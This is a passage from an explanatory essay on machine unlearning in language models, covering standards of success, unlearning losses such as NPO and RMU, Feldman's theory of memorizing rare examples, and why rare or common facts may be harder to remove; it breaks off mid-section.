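# Why rare hazardous facts may be harder to unlearn than common knowledge

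## What unlearning means, and what makes a fact rare

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer affects it, without retraining it from scratch. The term dates from 2015, when Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang used it for systems that could forget particular data on request. Most early work responded to privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers have since extended the term to removing toxic language, copyrighted novels and knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*).

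Suppose a language model has learned two harmless facts. One is that Paris is the capital of France, which appears in thousands of documents and in many phrasings. The other is that the bell of a certain village church weighs 412 kilograms, which appears only in one scanned parish newsletter. What would it take to remove each fact from the model?

Researchers disagree about whether rare hazardous facts are harder to unlearn than common knowledge. Learning theory gives a reason to expect that they are, because models tend to memorize rare examples one by one, and a dangerous detail from a single obscure paper might be such an example. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) found that image classifiers have more trouble unlearning examples they have memorized more strongly. But most experiments on language models point the other way. *Not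 All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) found frequent facts harder to remove than infrequent ones, and *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found the same for popular facts. Some of this conflict is about how models behave, but much of it arises because the studies use "success" and "rare" in different ways.

### Two standards of success

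The *forget set* is the data whose effect someone wants to remove from the model, and the *retain set* is the data whose effect should stay, usually everything else.

Under the *retraining standard*, unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the resulting model apart from one trained without the forget set. There is a formal version, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a computation reveals about any one record. Write $D$ for the training data, $S$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearned model. Training involves random choices, so the definition compares probabilities over possible models. For every set $B$ of possible models it requires

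$$\Pr[U \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues note, the only known exact solutions involve retraining, either of the whole model or of the affected parts of a system built from several. Looser guarantees do not help much with language models either: *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes such certificates as impractical for them. In practice researchers retrain a small model, if they can afford to, and compare its behavior with that of the unlearned one.

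Under the *removal standard*, unlearning succeeds if nobody can extract the knowledge from the model anymore, regardless of where the model learned it. This standard does not use a retrained model for comparison.

Suppose the forget set is one almanac page that gives Paris as the capital of France. A model retrained without that page still answers "Paris", because thousands of other pages remain. The original model therefore comes very close to meeting the retraining standard without any unlearning, but it fails the removal standard. Borisiuk and colleagues recorded a model that, after unlearning, gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette". That model meets the removal standard on this one question, but it would be far from meeting the retraining standard if the request covered only the almanac page.

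With the bell, the two standards nearly agree. The newsletter is the only source, so a model retrained without it has no way to learn the number, and both standards require the number to go. They can still come apart in how it goes. A retrained model would presumably give 412 kilograms about the same chance as 411 or 413. An unlearning method that drives the probability of 412 far below that of its neighbors produces a model that never gives the right answer but looks nothing like the retrained one. (Anyone who could read the model's probabilities might even recover the weight from the gap.)

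Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point with a diagram in which the forget set holds one star and two circles. A model retrained without that set still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it misclassifies the star because few other stars remain. They propose using "untraining" for reversing the effect of specific examples and reserving "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent. The target of unlearning, as they define it, is a model trained without any example of the concept. If the forget set contains every example, as it does for the bell, the two goals are the same.

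That second definition is close to the removal standard, but a little weaker. Strike out every sentence that names Paris as the capital, and the embassies, the ministries and the president's residence are all still there. A model could work the answer out. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give a less obvious case: a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because other phone numbers taught it what such numbers look like. They also describe a person whose records a developer has deleted, while records of similar people remain. A user who supplies that person's address and demographics might still get a correct guess about the person's health. (Their own use of the word "removal" covers only the influence of training data, which puts it nearer to the retraining standard.)

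The standards can differ widely in practice. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports results on a benchmark in which the forget set is a collection of news articles. On questions about those articles, the original model scored 62.9 and a model retrained without them scored 33.3. Some of the retrained model's score will be guesswork, but it meets the retraining standard perfectly and still scores more than half as high as the original. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the field's inconsistent evaluation to definitions that differ in this way.

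One of the two kinds of test that recur in the experiments is *membership inference*, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given text was in its training data. It mainly tests whether unlearning meets the retraining standard, because if an attacker can still pick out the forget set, the model differs from one retrained without it.

*Behavioral tests* examine what the model can say or do, for example by asking it questions or giving it the start of a text to complete. They mainly help assess whether a model meets the removal standard, but a model that answers a question wrongly may still answer correctly when the question is worded differently.

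### How the methods work

Almost every unlearning method for language models starts from the trained model and trains it further to lower the sum of two losses, one that damages performance on the forget set and one that protects performance on the retain set. Below, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget or the retain set.

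*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards. Where training made the forget set's responses more likely, gradient ascent makes them less likely:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

This loss has no lower bound. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training can always reduce the loss further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that the gradient keeps a roughly constant size even on an example the model already gets wrong, so training keeps changing the model long after the unlearning is done. They call the result catastrophic collapse, and the model ends up producing gibberish. In the news experiment above, gradient ascent reduced the scores on both the forget set and the retain set to zero. The drop on the retain set is *collateral damage*,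 the loss of knowledge or skill that unlearning should have left intact.

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much protection it gets:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, puts a floor under the forget loss. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

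$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^{\beta} / (\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta})$. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once a response has a tenth of its original probability, and it keeps shrinking as the probability falls further. Responses that NPO has already made unlikely therefore contribute less to later updates. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and that it becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero.

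NPO's brake has a drawback that affects comparisons of rare and common facts. NPO measures progress from each example's starting point, but a strongly memorized example starts much further from being forgotten than a weakly memorized one. Fan and colleagues found that NPO puts too much effort into the easy examples and too little into the hard ones. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, and scored each method by a statistical test of whether its output differs from a retrained model's (1 means no detectable difference). NPO scored 0.81 on the half of the forget set with longer answers and 0.58 on the half with shorter answers. It scored close to zero on strongly memorized examples. Rare and common facts can both have short answers, such as the weight of a bell and the name of a capital.

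Their variant, *SimNPO*, drops the frozen copy and divides by the length of the response, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, usually zero. When the task was to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 overall, NPO scored 0.79, and gradient ascent scored below 0.01.

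*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it for hazardous knowledge, alongside a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for such knowledge. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) in one chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the activation in the original model, the loss is

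$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ a large scaling factor and $\alpha$ the weight on protection. On hazardous text the first term drives the activations toward a large and meaningless vector, which later layers cannot easily process. On harmless text the second term holds them where they were. Nothing here aims at a retrained model. Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge from a limited sample of documents, which is the removal standard in all but name.

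None of these losses, in its basic form, distinguishes the words that carry a fact from the words around it. In a sentence about the bell, only "412" is specific to the newsletter; a model that had never seen the newsletter would still produce "kilograms" after "weighs". *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) measured the effect of this on TOFU, using a more stable relative of gradient ascent and scoring forgetting minus collateral damage on a scale to 100. The method scored 41.5 when it had no information about which words mattered, and 86.2 when the forget loss was restricted to the words that carry the information. The paper also found that carefully tuned RMU beat several newer methods that had looked better in earlier papers. So when a study reports that some kind of fact is hard to unlearn, the result applies to a method at a particular setting, and a different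 setting might well change it.

It is also unclear whether these methods delete anything. The review *SoK* (2025) separates methods that try to remove traces of the forgotten data from methods that only keep the model from expressing it, and it treats full erasure as hard to guarantee. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers by finding the internal features specific to a forgotten class and reactivating them. For most of the methods, most of the information returned. It also returned in models that Jang had retrained without the class but from a pretrained checkpoint. This weakens retraining as a standard, because a retrained model can keep information from its starting checkpoint. A *relearning test* briefly trains the unlearned model again and checks whether the supposedly removed knowledge returns faster than the model learns new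 knowledge. When Fan and colleagues retrained on a fifth of the TOFU forget set, unlearning weakened under both NPO and SimNPO, though more slowly under SimNPO.

### Four meanings of "rare"

A *rare fact*, unless qualified further, is one that appears in few training documents. Even in this plain sense, rarity is hard to measure. Krishnan and colleagues had access to the full training corpus of their larger model and counted how often a fact's subject and answer occur within 200 tokens of each other. Borisiuk and colleagues instead used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Page views give some indication of how well known a subject is, but much less of how well known any single fact about it is, so an obscure detail about Paris would count as popular. Borisiuk and colleagues also give the atomic number of hassium, 108, as an example of a rare fact, although it appears in every modern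 periodic table. Other experimenters avoid the counting problem by planting *canaries*, texts that they add to the training data a known number of times to measure memorization and removal.

A fact can also be rare in the sense that it appears in few different wordings. The filler text "lorem ipsum" appears in a huge number of documents in nearly identical form, so a model can learn it simply as a string. Writers have stated the capital of France in thousands of different ways. Experiments do not always separate the number of documents from the variety of wordings. In one study, Krishnan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, showing one group ten times as often as another and drawing a fresh sentence template for the repeats. This sensibly imitates how facts spread on the web, but the count and the variety of wordings rise together, so the result cannot show which of them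 made the frequent group harder to unlearn.

A third sense of "rare", the one closest to learning theory, is being unlike other data. The standard example is a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". Such examples tend to get a high *memorization score*, which is how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example was in its training data than when it was not. The fact about the bell is not clearly rare in this sense, because a sentence giving its weight looks like any other sentence giving the weight of a church bell, except for the number.

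Finally, a fact can be rare in the sense that it does not follow from anything else the model knows. Whether a fact is rare in this sense determines whether deleting its sources is enough to remove it. Suppose only one document states that 4,871 times 3,206 is 15,616,426. That fact is as rare as the bell by document count, but a model that can multiply could still work it out after the document is deleted. A film star's birthday may appear on thousands of pages, yet it does not follow from anything else on them. *Common knowledge* therefore covers both facts that appear in many documents and many wordings and facts that the model could infer from others it keeps.

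| Fact or text | Few documents | Few wordings | Unlike other data | Not inferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bell weighs 412 kilograms | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is the capital of France | no | no | no | no |
| The "lorem ipsum" passage | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4,871 × 3,206 = 15,616,426 | yes | yes | no | no |
| A film star's birthday | no | no | no | yes |

A hazardous detail could belong in several of these rows. A measurement that one laboratory made once, and that nobody could have predicted, is like the bell, so removing the effect of its single source should remove it from the model. A step that any competent chemist could derive from textbooks is like the multiplication, however few documents spell it out. Even after perfect retraining without the dangerous paper, a capable model could still derive that step.

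## The theory of why rare examples are memorized

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on many kinds of real data, a learner must memorize some rare training examples to reach the best possible accuracy. The standard account of learning instead treats memorization as a failure to find the pattern behind the examples. Image classifiers appear to memorize, since they usually fit their training data almost perfectly, including mislabeled photographs, even when they get many new photographs wrong. The expectation that rare hazardous facts will resist unlearning starts from Feldman's argument, which may not fully carry over from labels on photographs to facts in text.

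### Feldman's argument

Suppose a classifier has to tell birds from other animals. The bird photographs in its training data fall into many small groups: herons in flight, owls in close-up, wrens half hidden by leaves. Feldman calls such groups subpopulations and assumes that the classifier cannot reliably label one until its training data includes at least one member. Feldman also assumes that the frequencies have a long tail, which means that a large share of all photographs belongs to groups that are individually rare. This is usually modeled with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The classifier is not given the frequency of any particular group beforehand.

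In a training set of $n$ photographs, many subpopulations will have exactly one member, a *singleton*. If a singleton's group makes up about one in $n$ of all photographs, another member will probably turn up among the next $n$, and having memorized the singleton will help classify it. If the group is a thousand times rarer, memorizing the singleton will help very little. The classifier cannot determine from one photograph how common its group is, so to benefit from the useful singletons, it has to memorize the useless ones too.

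One of Feldman's examples lets us count both kinds. Half of the data comes from $n/2$ subpopulations with a frequency of $1/n$ each, and the other half from $n^2/2$ subpopulations with a frequency of $1/n^2$ each. With a million training examples, about 184,000 of the more frequent groups appear exactly once, as do roughly 500,000 of the very rare ones, so only 27% of the singletons are worth memorizing. A learner that could distinguish them could ignore the rest and make less than one extra error per million cases, but one that can't, and ignores all the singletons, gives up 184,000 groups that supply about 18% of future cases.

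The theorem makes this general. Write $\text{err}$ for the expected error of a learning algorithm on new cases, $\text{opt}$ for the lowest expected error any algorithm could reach, and $m_1$ for the number of singletons in the training data that the trained model labels wrongly. Then

$$\text{err} \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[m_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

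Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once. (The full theorem has similar terms for examples that appear twice, three times and so on. They can only raise the bound.)

Take a million training examples, 200,000 of them singletons, and let $\tau_1$ be half of one in a million. A learner that gets all the singletons wrong then has an excess error of at least

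$$200{,}000 \times 0.0000005 = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. That is the worst case, because the theorem counts singletons that the model labels wrongly, and a learner that declines to memorize can still guess. With two equally likely labels it would guess half of them right and lose 5 points, and with ten labels it would lose 9.

These inputs are close to what Feldman calculated for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples were singletons, and $\tau_1$ was $0.47/n$. It is below $1/n$ because the tail contains many rarer groups, any of which may appear once by chance. The loss was about 7 percentage points with ten labels and about 4 with two. With ten labels, even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%.

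Ignoring singletons adds significant error only when some subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman also proves that if every group is either well represented or vanishingly rare, a learner can ignore all the singletons with almost no added error. The weight of the village bell is probably vanishingly rare, since hardly anyone will ask about it. The theory gives a learner a reason to memorize it only because, after one mention, it looks like a fact that might come up again.

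Two extensions bring the result closer to real data. The first allows for wrong labels. Feldman multiplies the error added by not fitting each singleton by the margin by which its given label is more likely to be right than any other. As long as that margin is positive, the best strategy is still to fit the singletons, including the mislabeled ones. A mislabeled photograph of an ordinary cat doesn't need to be fitted, because the other ordinary cats show what the label should have been. The second extension allows for the same photograph almost never recurring. Memorizing one heron is then useful only if it changes how the classifier labels other herons, which Feldman assumes it does. The assumption holds for nearest-neighbor methods when the groups are well separated, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers. For deep networks it is a plausible conjecture.

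Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that the theory lumps together rare classes, unusual but valid examples, and noise. This criticism seems only half right, because Feldman's argument depends on the learner being unable to tell unusual but valid examples from noise. But a developer can read the documents and isn't limited in this way. A dangerous measurement from an obscure paper and a misprint in a parish newsletter may look equally unusual to the learner, but only the measurement would be worth unlearning.

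### The memorization score

The theorem is about fitting examples, and fitting is not yet memorizing. A classifier can label an ordinary cat correctly because thousands of other cats taught it how. To separate the two, Feldman defines the memorization score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

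Here $S$ is the whole training set (not the forget set), $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without example $i$, and $h$ is a model that the training procedure $A$ produces. If models label the ordinary cat correctly 98% of the time whether or not they trained on it, the cat's score is 0. If they label a strange photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the photograph's score is 0.85. So a model has to memorize exactly the labels that it fits but could not have predicted from the rest of the data.

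Computing the score directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which comes to millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with far fewer training runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each example was used to train about 70% of the networks and left out of the rest. Comparing these two groups gives an estimate of the example's score, and the same networks can be used for every example. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

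On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a score of at least 0.3. Visual inspection showed that the high-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled photographs, as the theory predicts. Removing that 32% from the training data lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, and it doesn't show that each memorized example helps with its own subpopulation, which is the theory's central claim.

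Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where networks labeled the test image correctly at least 15 percentage points more often when the training image was in their data. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had so large an effect. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, they found 35 pairs.

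In the most convincing check, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed every memorized training photograph that was paired with a test photograph, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% overall, but from 72.1% to 45.4% on the paired test photographs. That second drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the memorized photographs helped almost only with the few test photographs that resembled them. The strongest effects came mostly from near-duplicates and photographs taken in the same session, so some of the pairs are artifacts, but more than 80% of the effects were weaker than these.

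Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated parts of this on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. The most memorized review sentences were unusual for their class. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative sentences were positive, compared with 36% in the most memorized tenth. Removing the most memorized 30% of the review sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. These findings agree in direction with the image results, but the evidence is weaker because Zheng and Jiang obtained their scores from influence functions instead of retraining. Influence functions estimate from a single trained model how its predictions would change without an example. The review *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*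 reports that such estimates often correlate poorly with actual retraining results in deep networks, and recommends retraining where there is enough computing power.

In Feldman's argument, memorizing an example helps only with cases that resemble it. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove that a linear model that memorizes its training data can also handle a new case that combines several rare features, even if each feature appeared only once in training and no two appeared together. The expected error grows only with the noise in the labels and the number of rare features.

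They then tested the idea on small neural networks that had to add up the values of three images, mostly handwritten digits. Ten of the images were unfamiliar characters, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and included in only one training example. The test used new combinations that contained two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and summed the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorized the training data. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization, the loss was 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer failed in both cases, with a loss of about 23. The test reused the exact images from training, so it shows that a network can recombine stored items, but not that it would recognize the same character in different handwriting. Still, a model can in principle use a detail from one document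 to produce answers that no document contains, which is the more worrying possibility for hazardous knowledge.

### From labels to facts

This theory concerns labels, or something very like them. A reasonable way to apply it to what a language model knows is to treat all the sentences and questions about one fact as a subpopulation. The fact about Paris then has a large subpopulation, and the bell's weight has a tiny one. A learner that sees the bell's weight only once must either memorize it or not know it, as with the heron.

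The translation breaks down at the common end. A classifier that has seen ten thousand cats has learned what cats look like, and it can label a cat unlike any in its data. A model that has read ten thousand pages naming Paris as the capital of France has learned no rule from which capitals follow. It could not work out the capital of a country it had never read about. (It might guess the largest city, and for Australia it would be wrong.)

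Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, build this difference into a mathematical model. Each training example is a random vector with a label of $+1$ or $-1$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label follows a fixed rule, and with probability $\varepsilon$ a coin toss decides it. The coin-toss labels are the facts, and this definition does not involve frequency. As examples, they say a network should learn addition as a rule but probably has to memorize the capital of France. They score a network on both applying the rule to new inputs and recalling the coin-toss labels. A network with enough spare capacity can do both, but the amount of regularization (such as weight decay) that is best for the rule can damage recall of the facts. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the facts from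 label errors, so only the person scoring the network knows that they are worth keeping.

A related theorem about language models brings singletons back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define arbitrary facts as answers drawn at random, independently for each question, with birthdays as the standard case. Let $\text{sr}$ be the fraction of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. They prove that, with probability at least 99%, the model's rate of false answers satisfies

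$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for a birthday) and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If 20% of the examples are singletons and calibration is perfect, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

The errors in this proof come from facts that the training data never contained, not from singletons, so the result doesn't contradict Feldman. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced the same quantity for language models under the name "monofact estimate". A learner in this setting may memorize every birthday it has seen, but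 it can't infer the others, however many it knows. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often, but they still have to memorize it, as they would a stranger's.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the memorization score to text by comparing how accurately models predict a document's tokens when trained with and without that document. For each of three collections, they trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Among news articles, a text in capital letters scored 0.65, while near-identical reports on stock options scored under 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

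Much of that fall follows from the definition. If a document has ten near-copies, a model trained on a random quarter of the data has only about a 6% chance of missing all ten, so nearly all the models not trained on the original were trained on a copy. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that excludes common knowledge, such as their example that Paris is a city in France. But a score can be low either because the model learned a pattern that makes the text predictable or because it stored the same arbitrary fact from other documents.

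Deleting every document that states the fact would separate the two. The table gives the expected scores for a model that knows each statement and can do arithmetic.

| Statement | Documents that state it | Score after deleting one | Score after deleting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bell weighs 412 kilograms | one | high | high |
| A film star's birthday | thousands | near zero | high |
| 4,871 × 3,206 = 15,616,426 | one | near zero | near zero |
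| The past tense of "jump" is "jumped" | very many | near zero | near zero |

The model has memorized both the birthday and the bell's weight, but it learned the birthday from thousands of sources. The score doesn't show whether the model's weights hold many partial copies of the date or one strong trace. "Rare examples are memorized, common ones generalize" is thus a fair summary for patterns. The second half is wrong for arbitrary facts, because the model memorizes the common ones too, from many redundant sources.

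The first half is doubtful too, because a language model may fail to learn a rare fact at all. Feldman's theorem describes what the most accurate learner must do, and a real model can fall short of that. In the experiments by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, the hardest texts had low scores because even the models trained on them could not predict them well. Those models also went through their training data 60 times, so they were trained on even a "rare" document 60 times. Large language models usually make far fewer passes. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes what happens to a rare fact in ordinary training: the model learns it from one batch of text, then later batches on other subjects change the weights and overwrite it. Common knowledge lasts because it keeps appearing in the training data. How many exposures a fact needs depends on the model and its training.

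Direct comparisons of frequent and rare text can mislead because they depend heavily on the measure. *Memory Dial* (2026) trained language models with an adjustable pressure to memorize and found that frequent sequences were easier to memorize than rare ones at every setting. It measured memorization by how improbable the end of a sequence was under the model, with lower values meaning stronger memorization. With no added pressure, the values were 32.4 for frequent sequences and 36.8 for rare ones. But the paper ranked sequences by how common their tokens are, and any competent model assigns common tokens higher probability, whether or not it has memorized the sequence.

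*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the probability of a text's ending, given its beginning, by the probability of that ending on its own. Names of places and political figures then get low scores, since a model is likely to produce "United States of America" after many different openings. The strings with high scores return very few results in a web search, so models do memorize some very rare text. If a model can recall an arbitrary fact that very few documents state, it probably memorized the fact from those documents. Models lose many equally rare facts before anyone would need to unlearn them.

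## What the theory predicts when data are deleted

The memorization score and the retraining standard both compare a model trained on all the data with a model trained on everything except one example. If someone asks a developer to delete that example, the developer already has the first model, and unlearning must produce a model that matches the second. The score therefore measures how much unlearning must change the model's behavior on that example.

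Take the strange photograph with a score of 0.85 (95% accuracy after training on it, 10% without). Leaving the model untouched would satisfy the formal definition of unlearning only if

$$0.95 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0.10 + \delta.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, $\delta$ must be at least 0.85, the score itself, and if $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.25. For the ordinary cat, whose score is 0, both can be zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that when the score is near zero, the original model already behaves like the retrained one on that example, and unlearning is "unnecessary or trivial". Triantafillou and colleagues extend the point to models trained with differential privacy, which limits each example's effect. Deleting a single example from such a model requires almost no change, but removing a whole concept the model has learned well would still require a large change.

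The memorization score measures only an example's effect on itself. Deleting the parish newsletter might also change the answer to a different example, such as "Could four people lift the bell?" Triantafillou and colleagues call this cross-influence, and define it like the memorization score, except that the example left out of training and the example tested are different. If a forget set has high memorization scores but low cross-influence, perfect retraining makes the model fail only on the forget set. If both are high, some of the model's other answers also get worse, which is the correct result under the retraining standard.

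### One document or every document

Suppose that each document stating a fact teaches it to the model with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that the model has no other way to learn it. After $k$ documents, the chance that the model recalls the fact is

$$R(k) = 1 - 0.4^k.$$

Deleting one of the $k$ documents that state a fact lowers recall by $R(k) - R(k-1) = 0.6 \times 0.4^{k-1}$. Deleting the fact itself, meaning all $k$ documents, lowers recall by $R(k)$.

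| Documents stating the fact | Recall before deletion | Change if one document goes | Change if the fact goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.99 |

Whether the rare or the common fact is further from its target depends on the request. If someone wants one document deleted, the fact with a single source is about 39 times as far from its target as the fact with five. If someone wants the fact itself deleted, the fact with five sources is further from its target, but by much less. Recall can't exceed 1, so in this model a fact with five thousand sources is hardly any further from deletion than a fact with five. If experiments find that very common facts are much harder to remove than moderately common ones, something outside this model must explain the difference.

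Scores for single documents also don't add up to the score for the group. With five documents, each scores 0.015, for a total of about 0.08, but deleting all five lowers recall by 0.99. Most of that drop comes from deleting the last document. A developer who finds and deletes four of the five lowers recall only from 0.99 to 0.60, and one who finds and deletes 99 out of 100 also leaves recall at 0.60.

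Experiments with planted near-duplicates show the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) further trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these texts, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five, each group containing one true answer and four copies with a single token replaced at random. Including a unique text lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, while including a text with near-duplicates lowered it by only 0.50. Yet when prompted with the question, the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates far more closely, scoring 0.36 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap, against 0.07 for unique texts. Ranking the texts by how much each one lowered its own loss would therefore have put the most extractable ones at the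 bottom.

The $k$-document model does reasonably well here. With random halves of the data, it predicts that four near-duplicates would reduce a text's score to 24% of a unique text's score, and the measured figure was 35%. This is weak evidence for the model, since the 0.6 was an arbitrary choice and the experiment measured loss instead of recall. Near-duplicates are also a narrow kind of repetition. Pages that name Paris as the capital of France mostly share the fact but little of the wording, so removing near-duplicates from a training set won't make such a fact rare. It may not even remove all the near-duplicates. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues still found some among the low-scoring documents of a web collection that had already been deduplicated.

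The theory leaves out a good deal. Real documents copy one another, so the tenth reprint of a press release probably teaches a language model less than the first. Later training can overwrite a fact that the language model saw once. A language model may also infer a fact after every source has been deleted, in which case perfect retraining changes recall by less than the last column shows. The theory treats recall as all or nothing, so it can't represent a fact that is held more firmly after a thousand documents than after five. Most importantly, these figures measure the distance between an original model and a retrained one, not how much work an unlearning method would need to get from one to the other.

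### From distance to work

Zhao and colleagues expect unlearning to take more work when the gap is larger. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, argue the opposite, that the more a model has memorized, the more easily it forgets. They study a method that takes steps to raise the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The model starts at a minimum of the training loss, and they ask whether these steps drive it away from that minimum or it keeps returning.

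The theory's prediction depends on a property called coherence, roughly the extent to which the loss on different examples curves in the same directions around the minimum. If the forget and retain examples share those directions, the forget and retain steps largely cancel out and the model stays where it is. But if the model has memorized details by fitting random noise in each example, the noise in one example points in a direction almost unrelated to the noise in any other, so the retain set does little to pull the model back. By analogy, "412" has no other pages to reinforce it, unlike "Paris", which has thousands.

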